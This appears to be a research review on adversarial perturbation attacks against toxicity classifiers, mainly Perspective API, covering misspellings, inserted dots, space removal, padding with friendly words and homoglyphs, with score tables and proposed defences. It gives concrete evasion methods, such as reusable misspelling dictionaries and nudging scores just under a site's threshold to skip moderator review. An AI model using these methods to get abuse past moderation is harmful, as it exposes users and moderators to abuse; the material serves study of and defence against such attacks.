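# Adversarial perturbation attacks on toxicity classifiers

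## How a toxicity classifier reads text, and what counts as an attack on it

A toxicity classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a toxicity score, a number from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find the text toxic. News sites, forums and gaming platforms use these programs because people post more comments than moderators can read. Some writers try to get abuse past them, often by altering the spelling slightly. Anyone who reads "you are an id.iot" understands the insult, but a classifier may score it as harmless. Researchers call this kind of edit a perturbation, which is a small change that a person or program makes to the text while trying to keep its message readable. Published tests on a working toxicity classifier go back to February 2017, when Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, lowered the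 scores of insults with misspellings and stray dots.

### Perspective API

Much of the research concerns Perspective API, the service that Hosseini and colleagues tested. Jigsaw, a unit within Google, launched it in February 2017 as a free service that websites can send comments to for scoring. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service also returns separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and other attributes, and covers 18 languages. Jigsaw (2021) announced that by February 2021 the API was processing 500 million requests a day for users that included the New York Times, the comment platforms Coral and OpenWeb, and the gaming platform FACEIT. Jigsaw is now closing the service. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*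 gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, offers no direct help with migration, and attributes the decision to lower demand for a standalone tool.

Jigsaw changed the model behind Perspective over time. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, criticises Jigsaw for retraining it without version numbers or a change log. The review cites a team that rescored a well-known set of text prompts with a later version: about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. A Perspective score therefore depends on when it was obtained. An insult that scored low in 2017 may have scored high a few years later, and nobody will be able to repeat any of the tests after the shutdown.

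### From a comment to a decision

A classifier works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into units called tokens and converts each one to an integer ID. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the IDs come from a vocabulary, a fixed list of strings. The model uses each ID to look up a vector, which is a list of numbers for that token, and combines the vectors of the whole text into a score. In training, developers adjust the model's numbers, including the vectors, until the scores fit labels that people gave to sample comments. For the original Perspective, panels of ten people rated each comment, according to Hosseini and colleagues.

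Each site sets the threshold at which it acts on a score. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page from 2017, describes a procedure with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scores above that gets a warning and a chance to reword it. If the new version scores below 0.8, the site posts it normally. Otherwise, the comment is held until a human moderator accepts or rejects it. A plugin for the forum software Discourse suggests thresholds of about 0.85 for warning the writer and 0.9 for flagging a post to moderators. FACEIT used the score to issue warnings or bans, with a human moderator handling appeals. The New York Times used it to decide which comments its moderators should see first and to approve those most likely to pass. In Coral's procedure, an attacker gains most by getting a comment's score just below the threshold, because the site then posts the comment without a moderator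 checking it first.

Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw normalised the toxicity scores on a sample that was half toxic and half not, and that a score corresponds neither to agreement among raters nor to severity. They dispute the interpretation, which a GitHub user quotes from an explanation for developers, that a score of 0.8 means 8 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. They also found that researchers often applied ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 without reporting them. A comment that scores 0.75 therefore counts as toxic in some papers but would have appeared without a warning on a site using Coral's default threshold.

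### Three ways to cut up "id.iot"

Whether a dot in the middle of a word matters depends first of all on the tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | "idiot" | "id.iot" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | one known word | one unknown token |
| Subword | usually one known piece | "id", ".", "iot", or smaller pieces |
| Byte | 105 100 105 111 116 | 105 100 46 105 111 116 |

The simplest word tokenizers split text at spaces and look up each piece in a vocabulary. "Idiot" is in the vocabulary and "id.iot" is not, so the model receives the unknown token, a single placeholder for every word outside the vocabulary. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) describes an attack program, DeepWordBug, that exploits this weakness. It misspells the words that matter most, so the model gets a vector that probably has little in common with the original. The same vector stands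 for a rare surname or a product code, so the model cannot recover the insult from it. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues noticed that Perspective gave most misspelled and random words the same score, 34%. A shared placeholder would produce that pattern, but the pattern does not prove that Perspective had one.

Subword tokenizers avoid most unknown tokens. They learn a vocabulary of frequent strings from a large body of text, keep common words whole and build rare ones from pieces. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (2026) describes the main methods: WordPiece, Unigram (a statistical method) and byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols. BERT, the 2018 Google language model that many toxicity classifiers build on, uses WordPiece. Its tokenizer first cuts at punctuation, so the dot forces a break, and then repeatedly takes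 the longest string in the vocabulary that matches the start of what remains. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) shows "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", split into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which has anything to do with nature.

Splitting a word is harmless in itself. *Lone Pine at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) mentions that BERT's tokenizer cuts even an unaltered "moron" into "mo" and "ron", and a model can learn from its training comments that this pair is an insult. Problems arise when the split produces a sequence that those comments rarely or never contained. Some typos do less harm because they leave the stem intact. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss" splits into "robust", "ness" and "s".

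*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that, at the same noise level, edits to characters changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as edits to whole words, across five tokenizers that included WordPiece and byte-pair encoding. Part of that gap probably arises because a tenth of the characters in a text are spread over far more than a tenth of its words. Many newer tokenizers can encode a symbol missing from their vocabulary as single bytes, which avoids the unknown token but still produces unfamiliar fragments.

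A byte reader has no learned vocabulary. It reads the numbers a computer uses to store the text, so the dot only adds one number, 46, to the sequence. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) gave vulnerability to misspelling and obfuscation as one reason for leaving fixed vocabularies, and Jigsaw put a byte-reading model into service for ten new languages in December 2021. Similar inputs can still get different scores, because the model has to learn that the extra byte makes no difference. An edit that looks trivial to people can also be larger in bytes. For example, the Cyrillic о takes two bytes, while the Latin o takes one.

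### The definition of an adversarial example

Let *f*(*x*) be the toxicity score of a text *x*, *t* the threshold, and *h*(*x*) the label that human readers give the text, toxic or not. Take a text with *h*(*x*) = toxic. An edit from *x* to *x′* produces an adversarial example when three conditions hold:

1. *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*: the classifier catches the original.
2. *f*(*x′*) < *t*: it misses the edited version.
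3. *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*): people still judge the text toxic.

In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues used a looser definition of a successful attack. The edited comment had to keep the same abusive language and get a significantly lower score, but the score didn't have to fall below a threshold. An edit that lowers a comment's score from 0.95 to 0.82 meets this definition, but a site with a threshold of 0.8 would still treat the comment the same way.

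The third condition, label preservation, depends on how people judge the text, not on the model. Without it, replacing "idiot" with "friend" would count as an attack because it lowers the score, even though a site wants that kind of change when it warns a commenter. Jigsaw's 2021 announcement reports a controlled study with the publisher McClatchy in which 40 percent of users changed their comment after such feedback. The new version's score cannot show whether the writer has become more polite or has only added a dot to the insult.

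A researcher can compute *f*(*x′*) for a million texts overnight but has to ask people for *h*(*x′*), so many attack programs use a stand-in for the human label. DeepWordBug uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes between two strings, to keep the new word close to the old one. But a small edit distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since "id.iot" and "idiom" are both one change away from "idiot". The human label also depends on who gives it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people's experience of harassment and their attitudes to filtering correlate with what they rate as toxic. In practice *h* is usually a majority vote, so a borderline comment's label can change when different people vote.

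### Families of edits

The largest family of attacks changes letters inside a word. Writers swap two letters ("stuipd"), repeat them, drop them or put punctuation between them. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "iiiddioot". Ordinary users also do this without an attack program. *ToxCCIn* (2021) notes that many write "I.d.i.o.t.s" to get around automatic detection. Obfuscation is the general name for disguising words so that people can still recognise them but filters cannot, whoever does it and for whatever reason.

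Other edits change the spaces rather than the letters. In word-boundary removal, the writer deletes the spaces between several words, and a word tokenizer treats the resulting string as a single unknown word. Benign-word insertion leaves the insult intact and adds friendly words. Because the score covers the whole text, these words can lower it even when the classifier detects the abuse.

Other attacks exploit the difference between what a screen displays and what a computer stores. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a. Leetspeak uses digits and symbols that merely resemble letters, as in "id10t". Kang and colleagues classify that spelling under homoglyphs, although any reader can see the digits. *perturber* (2026), a catalogue of edits for testing language models, includes invisible characters that split words into extra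 tokens. It also lists a control character that makes text run from right to left. Many programs then display the sentence backwards, so it is doubtful that this edit preserves the label, although the catalogue's edits are supposed to keep the meaning.

Finally, a writer can change the script or the language. Transliteration writes one language in the script of another, such as Hindi in Latin letters, and code-mixing uses two or more languages in one text. Millions of people write this way without trying to evade a filter, so the same text may be an attack or someone's normal way of writing.

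Coded and implied abuse falls outside all these families. "Some people should leave voting to the grown-ups" is an insult with no misspellings. The tokenizer handles every word correctly, and if the classifier misses the insult, it is because the meaning depends on background knowledge, so correcting spelling would not help. In 2022 Lees and colleagues found that their byte-reading model handled disguised spelling better than its rivals did. But on covert toxicity such as microaggressions, it told toxic from harmless texts little better than chance, even after further training.

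### What the attacker can see

Most of the attacks that follow are black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit text and see the output but has no access to the model's parameters. In 2017 that meant typing phrases into Perspective's public demonstration page and reading the score. A commenter on a site that uses Coral's procedure learns only whether the warning appears.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which word influences the result most. *Adv-BERT* tested a BERT model that classified film-review sentences as positive or negative. One typo in the most influential word cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, compared with about 86% for a typo in a random word. Black-box programs use queries to estimate each word's influence instead. DeepWordBug ranks the words by their effect on the output, and the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the length of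 the text. Attacking a comment of a few dozen words therefore takes little effort, unless the site limits how often someone may try.

### Four measures that do not convert into one another

Researchers report the damage in different units. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of texts classified correctly before the attack whose label the attack flips. F1 combines precision (how many of the flagged texts are toxic) and recall (how many of the toxic texts the classifier flags):

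F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots the share of toxic texts caught against the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a sample has 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones, and the classifier catches 90 of the toxic ones and wrongly flags 20 of the harmless ones. An attacker then perturbs the toxic comments and gets 45 of those 90 to score below the threshold.

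| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | – | 50% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| F1 (toxic class) | 0.86 | 0.55 |

This attack looks minor when measured by accuracy but severe when measured by its success rate. The mix of comments in the sample matters as much as the choice of measure: with 100 harmless comments instead of 900 and the same rate of false alarms, accuracy would fall from about 94% to about 71%. The change in AUC depends on how far the scores of the 45 comments fall. If they fell to just under the threshold, the comments would still outrank nearly all the harmless ones and AUC would hardly change, but if they fell to the bottom of the scale, AUC would drop by about 0.45.

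Published figures show the same spread. The larger model of Lees and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.977 on English comments from Perspective's own traffic, an F1 of 0.551 on hateful tweets and, after extra training for the task, an accuracy of 90.8% on hate expressed with emoji. These results aren't comparable because they use different measures and different texts. A drop in one measure is informative when it is measured from the same classifier's score on the same texts before the edit. Comparing two papers requires the same measure, similar data and a similar amount of editing.

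## The first attacks on Google's Perspective API, 2017 to 2019

When Perspective opened in February 2017, its public demonstration page showed sample comments on climate change, Brexit and the US election. On 24 February Hosseini and colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Washington, took nine insulting sentences from these samples and altered the spelling of the insults by hand until the scores dropped sharply. Other researchers later ran the same sentences through newer versions of Perspective, some as late as 2022, so a single set of edits can be followed over five years.

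### Nine sentences from the demonstration page

Hosseini and colleagues edited words in four ways: adding a dot between two letters, doubling a letter, swapping two letters and, in one sentence, putting spaces between all the letters of a word. In a second experiment, they kept the original spelling and added "not" to each sentence.

| Insult and altered spelling | Original | Altered | With "not" |
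|---|---|---|---|
| idiot → idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| stupid → st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| idiots, uneducated → i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| idiots, nationalists, lies → idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| stupid, ignorant → st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| stupid → stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| idiots → id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| moron → mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
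| Screw → S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The spelling edits lowered the average score from 0.85 to 0.14, about the level of a harmless comment. Adding one "i" to the first sentence, which calls anyone who disagrees about climate change an idiot, lowered its score from 0.84 to 0.20.

These results show that such edits existed and that a person with no technical knowledge could find them. Hosseini and colleagues don't report an attack success rate. They describe an attacker who keeps trying until the score falls, but not how many attempts failed first. They also deliberately used different edits on different words instead of looking for the most damaging one, so readers can't tell from their figures whether adding a dot works better than doubling a letter.

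The sample is also very small, and it came from a showcase rather than a random draw from real comments. Even in a random sample, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate of about 72%, because 0.72⁹ is roughly 0.05. The showcase sentences are short, and each contains a few plain insults, so editing one or two words hides most of what the classifier could detect. A long abusive comment would need more edits. Nobody asked readers to rate the altered sentences either, although readers would almost certainly still recognize the insult in "idiiot".

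### Transfer, random spellings and the feedback form

Hosseini and colleagues noticed that an edit which worked in one sentence was likely to work in others. "St.upid" appears in two of the nine sentences, and both scored very low. An attacker could therefore build a dictionary with one or more working misspellings for every insult. The attacker could do all the trial and error in advance on the demonstration page, then post on a real site without any failed attempts there.

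They did not count how often edits transferred, and not every misspelling worked, since they found Perspective somewhat robust to sentences in which they had altered the insult at random. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the uniform 0.34 for misspelled words came from a shared unknown token, because any misspelling outside the vocabulary would then have worked. Perhaps the vocabulary included some common misspellings, which the model had learned to treat as insults.

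Wunderlin's bachelor's thesis at the University of Zurich, *Adversarial Attacks in German Hate Speech Detection* (2022), cites a report by Rieder and Skop that one production version of Perspective used GloVe, a set of word vectors with a fixed vocabulary. This makes the unknown-token explanation more likely, but it is unclear whether the February 2017 version also used GloVe.

The demonstration page also asked users whether they agreed with a score. Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learned from the answers, and they warned of poisoning, an attack on the training data instead of the text. A group of users could report abusive phrases as harmless until the model gave those phrases low scores. Hosseini and colleagues did not test this attack.

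### Three proposed defences and Jigsaw's reply

Hosseini and colleagues suggested three defences. The first was adversarial training, in which developers add altered insults to the training data with their original labels. They doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. A count of the variants of "idiot" supports this doubt. The word has four places for a dot, five letters to double and four neighbouring pairs to swap, so a single edit can produce 13 spellings, and combining edits produces more.

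They also suggested running a spelling checker before the classifier. They expected this to catch many of the edits but also to raise more false alarms, presumably because a checker can turn a rare name or an innocent typo into an insult. In 2018, Rodriguez and Galeano tried to defend Perspective by cleaning up the text.

The third defence was to block a user temporarily after several comments over the threshold. Hosseini and colleagues named no weakness in it, but one follows from their finding on transfer. Blocking penalises people who experiment on the site, but it does nothing against someone who arrives with a finished dictionary of altered words.

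Jigsaw replied within days. Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API* (2017) printed a statement by CJ Adams, Perspective's product manager. Adams praised the research and invited academics to work with Jigsaw on the model's shortcomings. He also conceded the main point, that Perspective could only detect patterns similar to the toxic examples it had already seen. Google had already called Perspective an early-stage technology in its launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*.

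Adams added that users could submit corrections through the API and that Jigsaw would use them to improve the model. This confirmed the assumption behind the poisoning warning, but Adams did not say how Jigsaw would check the corrections before using them. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, said in the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* that Jigsaw would probably start adding adversarial examples to its training data; the nine published sentences were obvious candidates.

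### Letting a program choose the words

In 2018 a group in an undergraduate research programme at the New York Institute of Technology automated the attack with a program that replaced whole words instead of misspelling them. The group presented the work as a poster, *Adversarial Text Generation for Google's Perspective* (Brown, Jain and colleagues, 2018), and a conference paper with Edwin Jain as first author appeared the same year.

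Perspective returned only scores, so the group built a surrogate, a model that imitates the target and whose parameters they could see. They trained it on unlabelled comments and the scores Perspective returned for them. They then attacked the surrogate with a method developed for images, which nudges the numbers representing the input in the direction that changes the label. A nudged word vector rarely matches the vector of a real word, so the program looked up nearby words and chose one close in meaning. Finally, they sent the altered comment to Perspective.

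The attack worked 25% of the time with 10,000 queries and three replaced words per comment. More queries made no difference, which suggests that even a rough copy of Perspective was good enough. The success rate rose in proportion to how much the comment was changed, and the attack consistently failed on longer comments because they contained too many toxic words. This supports the suspicion that the nine short sentences from 2017 were easy to attack.

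The poster's examples show why even a 25% success rate may be too high. In one, the program replaced a vulgar word with "but" and left the rest of the comment unchanged, and the score fell from 81% to 25%. In the other, it replaced "ignorant" in a remark about "ignorant racist people" with "not". The score fell from 76% to 46%, but the altered comment refers to "not racist people", and Brown and colleagues call its meaning "murky". It may not meet the label-preservation condition for an adversarial example, and the poster doesn't report how many of the successes have this problem.

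### "Not an idiot"

Hosseini and colleagues tested for the opposite error, a false alarm, by adding "not" to the nine sentences. This lowered the scores by only 0.06 to 0.15. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 0.83, and the sentence that ends "you're not an idiot" scored 0.73. At a threshold of 0.8, four of the nine negated sentences would have drawn a warning.

Not all nine sentences are clearly harmless. "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated" could be defending the people it describes or clumsily insulting someone else, and no readers were asked how they understood it. But "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" is hardly abusive, and it scored 0.65. This is probably because training comments containing "idiot" or "moron" are nearly always labelled toxic, while "not" appears in comments of every kind and so has little effect on the score.

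Other tests from 2018 had similar results. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) added a common swear word to friendly sentences, which raised Perspective's toxicity score for "You are great" from 0.03 to 0.82. In *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection*, Noever (2018) submitted an apology in which Twitter's chief executive told his staff that "we suck at dealing with abuse and trolls". Perspective scored it at 0.77. A version with "don't suck" and "never sucked" scored 0.64, and one that replaced the first "suck" with "not good" and ended with a promise to improve scored 0.35. Changing "abuse and trolls" to "fame and fortune" in that last version lowered the score to 0.06, so the mention of abuse had accounted for most of the remaining score.

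Alexiou and Mertoguno (2023), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tried to correct the error without retraining by putting a layer of logical rules around an existing classifier. One group of methods splits a comment into phrases, scores each phrase, reverses the score of any phrase that contains a negation and combines the results into a weighted total. The weights come either from the number of words in each phrase or from repeated queries that estimate how much weight Perspective gives it. A second group replaces the negated word with its opposite and scores the rewritten sentence. This is slow, because the number of rewritings grows exponentially with the number of negated words, and it fails for swear words that have no opposite in a thesaurus.

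Perspective alone scored the first of the nine negated sentences at 0.80, while the methods that reverse scores put it between 0.11 and 0.29. For a larger test, Alexiou and Mertoguno took toxic comments, used Perspective to find the words that raised the score most, and negated those words. They counted a result as correct if the negated comment scored below 0.5.

| Method | First test set | Second test set |
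|---|---|---|
| Perspective alone | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Reversed scores, weighted by word count | 82% | 87% |
| Reversed scores, weights estimated by queries | 84% | 86% |
| Opposites, two variants | 42% and 37% | 40% and 40% |

The gap is very large, but the test favours the new methods. Every comment in it counts as harmless, so a program that gave all texts a low score would reach 100%. Some of the comments are not, in fact, harmless. In one that Alexiou and Mertoguno discuss, several highly toxic words remain after the negation, so a high score from Perspective is arguably right. The results show that Perspective largely ignored negation, but not that a site could install the rules without letting real abuse through. For instance, a writer could add "not" to an insult to trigger them.

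### The same sentences in 2018 and 2022

Gröndahl and colleagues also repeated the 2017 spelling edits on all nine sentences. Ye, Le and Lee retested two of the sentences in 2022 and reported the results in *NoisyHate* (2023).

| Altered spelling | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| st.upid | 0.02 | 0.38 | – |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.15 | 0.79 | – |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.17 | 0.90 | – |
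| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.11 | 0.53 | – |
| stuipd | 0.17 | 0.82 | – |
| id.iots | 0.12 | 0.70 | – |
| mo.ron | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| S c r e w | 0.17 | 0.78 | – |

Within about a year, the altered sentences' average score had risen from 0.14 to 0.72. Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that Jigsaw had updated Perspective and that it now handled such edits better. But the five sentences altered only with dots scored between 0.38 and 0.79 in 2018, while the other four scored between 0.78 and 0.94. People often double a letter by accident or for emphasis, so the training comments may have contained more words like "idiiot" than words like "st.upid". With only nine sentences, the difference could equally be due to the particular words.

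How much Perspective had improved by 2018 depends on the threshold. The nine unaltered sentences now scored 0.88 or more, so a site would have caught them all at any usual setting. Of the nine sentences as edited in 2017, only the first "st.upid" sentence still got through at a threshold of 0.5. At Coral's default of 0.8, six still got through without a warning, even though nearly all the scores had risen. Gröndahl and colleagues then got all nine below 0.40 by removing the spaces and adding the word "love".

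By 2022 the score for the "mo.ron" sentence had reached 0.86, above Coral's threshold. Ye and colleagues did not retest "st.upid", the weakest case of 2018, but they did retest two sentences from attacks published in 2019, whose scores had recovered less fully. In the original attacks, a single wrong letter in a swear word had lowered one sentence's score from 0.79 to 0.07, and lookalike characters in a politician's name had lowered the other's from 0.92 to 0.27. The two sentences now scored 0.55 and 0.74, respectively.

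Kahu and Ahuja (2025), in *All You Need is "Leet"*, also report that the altered sentences from 2017 now receive high scores, but they give no figures. Their paper appeared in May 2025, but it refers to the parcel bombs sent to critics of President Trump in October 2018 as happening "last year". They probably ran the check in 2019, so it is weak evidence about recent versions of Perspective.

The byte-reading model that Jigsaw introduced in December 2021 probably doesn't explain the improvement in English. According to Wunderlin, only newly added languages ran on it in late 2022, while those already available still used the older model. Jigsaw more likely retrained the older model on new examples, as Adams had promised. If so, the famous sentences are a poor test of how Perspective handled edits it had not been trained on, because they had been public since 2017 and Jigsaw could have included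 them in the training data. Ye and colleagues also tested disguised spellings that people had written on social media. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective classified 81.4% of those comments correctly with normal spelling and 67.2% with the disguised words.

Despite this record, *Not-in-Perspective* claims that Perspective has not significantly improved. The paper can look recent because it reappeared online in February 2026, but Alexiou and Mertoguno presented it at a conference in Greece in July 2023, and it cites web pages that they last opened in April 2022. Their tests are therefore about as old as those of Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues altered the spelling of insults, and Perspective had clearly improved on the published examples. Alexiou and Mertoguno instead left the spelling alone and added "not". Perspective had made no visible progress on that error, scoring the first negated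 sentence 0.73 in 2017 and 0.80 in their test.

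## Removing spaces and adding harmless words

The "love" attack that brought all nine Perspective sentences below 0.40 in 2018 deleted the spaces and added a friendly word, without changing a letter of the insult. Gröndahl and colleagues had first tried both kinds of edit, along with swapped letters and leetspeak, on seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier papers. They could retrain these classifiers and inspect their vocabularies, which nobody outside Google could do with Perspective, so they could learn much more about why the edits work.

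### Seven classifiers and six attacks

Two of the classifiers work on characters. Their features are n-grams (runs of one to five neighbouring characters) taken from Wikipedia discussion comments. One is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the sum into a score, and the other is a small neural network. The remaining five work on whole words and were trained on tweets. They are another logistic regression, an LSTM (a neural network that processes words in order and carries information forward), and three copies of CNN+GRU, each trained on different data. CNN+GRU is a neural network that picks out short word patterns and then processes them in order.

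The Wikipedia data contain 13,590 personal attacks and 102,274 ordinary comments. The tweet datasets are smaller and define hate in different ways. One separates 1,430 hateful tweets from 19,190 that are merely offensive, another puts racist and sexist tweets in a single class, and the smallest has only 414 hateful tweets, aimed at refugees and Muslims. Four of the model designs scored about equally well when trained on the same data, but none did well on a dataset it wasn't trained on. *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for love*, Aalto University's press release about the work, therefore advises researchers to focus more on the data than on model design. Of the seven models compared, both character models were trained on Wikipedia and all the word models on Twitter, so some of the difference in how well they resist attacks may come from the data.

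Gröndahl and colleagues altered only the hateful texts in each test set, using six simple black-box attacks.

| Attack | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | swaps two inner letters of a word | you are an idoit |
| Leetspeak | replaces letters with digits | you are an 1d10t |
| Adding spaces | splits each content word in two at a random point | you are an id iot |
| Removing spaces | deletes every space | youareanidiot |
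| Common words | adds 10 to 50 frequent English words | you are an idiot people water year … |
| Harmless words | adds 10 to 50 words from the harmless training texts | you are an idiot thanks article … |

Only the last attack requires the attacker to know or guess something about the training data.

The main defence was adversarial training. For each attack, the team doubled the training set by adding an altered copy of every text, including harmless ones. They also tried a spelling checker against typos and, for the character models, removing the spaces from all texts before training and testing.

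The results below are F1 scores on the hateful class. "Retrained" means after adversarial training against the attack in the column to its left.

| Classifier | Unaltered | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Retrained | Common words added | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Words, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
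| Words, CNN+GRU (same tweets as the LSTM) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Typos and leetspeak also did more harm to the word models. Typos lowered the LSTM's score to 0.40 and leetspeak lowered it to 0.19, while the character-based logistic regression stayed at about 0.60 with either. Retraining recovered nearly all the loss from leetspeak, because the program always turns a given word into the same string.

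### Why removing spaces does more damage than adding them

An added space breaks "idiot" into "id" and "iot", which a word model usually replaces with two unknown tokens. The insult is gone, but the model still receives a sequence of words. The program does not change short function words, and some fragments are in the vocabulary. This was enough for the LSTM to keep an F1 of 0.42.

Removing the spaces turns a comment into one unknown token. The model receives the same input for "youareanidiot" and "thankyouforyourhelp", so it gives both the same score. If that score is below the threshold, the model misses every toxic comment written this way, and F1 falls to zero.

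In principle the score could also be above the threshold, in which case the model would flag every comment without spaces and the attack would fail. Gröndahl and colleagues discovered by accident that, in the CNN+GRU model with the smallest training set, the unknown token counted as evidence of harmless text. The model had seemed unusually good at recognising that offensive tweets were not hateful, but more than 40% of the words in those tweets were outside its small vocabulary, and the unknown tokens had lowered the scores.

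Retraining cannot protect a word model against the removal of spaces. Adding "youareanidiot" to the training data puts one new word in the vocabulary and links it to the hateful class, which helps only when someone posts exactly that comment again, because "youareatotalidiot" is a different word. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words yields 10¹⁵ possible five-word comments, too many for any training set to cover. Splitting a word produces far fewer variants. A word of *n* letters can be split in *n* − 1 places, so "idiot" can be split in four ways, and retraining brought the LSTM back to 0.64 against this attack.

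A character model can still detect "idiot" inside "youareanidiot", but it loses the n-grams that contain a space, such as the one that marks the beginning of a word, and gains meaningless ones that run across two words. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the lost word boundaries explain the fall in F1 from 0.75 to 0.54. Retraining restored the full 0.75. Stripping spaces from every text worked almost as well, at 0.74, and also makes added spaces irrelevant. Khieu (2019), in *TSAR*, a master's project at San José State University, rebuilt the same classifiers, but stripping the spaces brought F1 back to only 0.64, compared with 0.76 before the attack. For the LSTM, Khieu used a program that predicts where the spaces belong and restores them before classification, which raised F1 from 0.00 to 0.67.

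Gröndahl and colleagues admit that text without spaces is noticeably harder to read, but they argue that people can recover the message because few English sentences turn into a different sentence when the spaces move. They did not test this on readers, and the effort must grow with the length of the comment. Kahu and Ahuja avoided most of this problem by replacing each space with an underscore, which keeps the words visibly apart. In their tests on Perspective, probably from 2019, underscores moved 78.5% of a set of tweets out of the range they called toxic (scores above 0.66), compared with 79.8% for removing the spaces and 31.2% for putting typos in the most toxic words. HateSonar, an open-source classifier, missed more of the tweets with underscores than of those without spaces.

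### The asymmetry argument

Adding harmless words to an abusive text gives the classifier evidence that the text is harmless, while leaving the insult intact. Gröndahl and colleagues trace this weakness to a mismatch between the task and the method. Adding abuse to a kind text makes it abusive, but an abusive text can remain abusive after kind words are added. A moderator therefore wants to know whether a text contains any abuse, whereas most classifiers weigh everything in the text and decide by whether abusive or harmless content prevails. Spammers exploited the same weakness years earlier with "good word attacks", padding their messages with words typical of legitimate email.

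A toy logistic regression makes the mechanism visible. The numbers are invented for illustration. The model starts from a bias of −1, adds 4 if it finds the insult and subtracts 2 if it finds "love". It then converts the sum *z* into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

| Text | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| you idiot | −1 + 4 = 3 | 0.95 |
| you idiot love | −1 + 4 − 2 = 1 | 0.73 |
| youidiot | −1 | 0.27 |
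| youidiot love | −1 − 2 = −3 | 0.05 |

Adding "love" without removing the spaces lowers the insult's score below a threshold of 0.8, but not below 0.5. Removing the spaces stops the model from recognising the insult, so the insult's weight is not counted and only the bias remains. With both edits, the score is the same as for "love" by itself, because "love" is the only word the model recognises.

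The second row also shows that the model treats adding "love" to an insult the same as adding an insult to a loving message. Both can produce a score of 0.73 because the model uses only the sum, which is the same in either order.

In this toy model, a neutral word has a weight of zero and changes nothing. Other classifiers average over the words of a text, so even neutral words help the attacker. A one-word insult contributes a fifth of the average in a five-word text but only a fiftieth in a 50-word text. Padding can therefore work by counter-evidence or by dilution, and the attacks with 10 to 50 words probably used both.

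Padding barely affected the word-based logistic regression, whose F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.48 with common words and to 0.45 with words from harmless texts. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which most non-hateful tweets were offensive, so ordinary words were weak evidence against hate. Retraining lowered this model's F1 further, to 0.44 and 0.30 respectively, but recovered most of the loss on the other six models. *Evading hate-speech detection* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018), a poster on the typo and padding attacks, also found that training with common words harmed word-based logistic regression but did not markedly harm other models.

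### Added words that do change the meaning

Unrelated harmless text does not stop a post that contains abuse from being abusive, and there is some direct evidence for this. In *AAA*, a method for testing abuse detectors, Calabrese, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2021) objected that 10 to 50 extra words after a tweet look artificial, so they added one to five hashtags instead. They chose the hashtags from the words that best predicted harmless posts in the training data. Three annotators checked 100 of the altered abusive posts and agreed that all were still abusive. The researchers also put an abusive tweet in front of a harmless one. All three annotators called the result abusive in 94 of 100 cases, and two of the three did in the other six.

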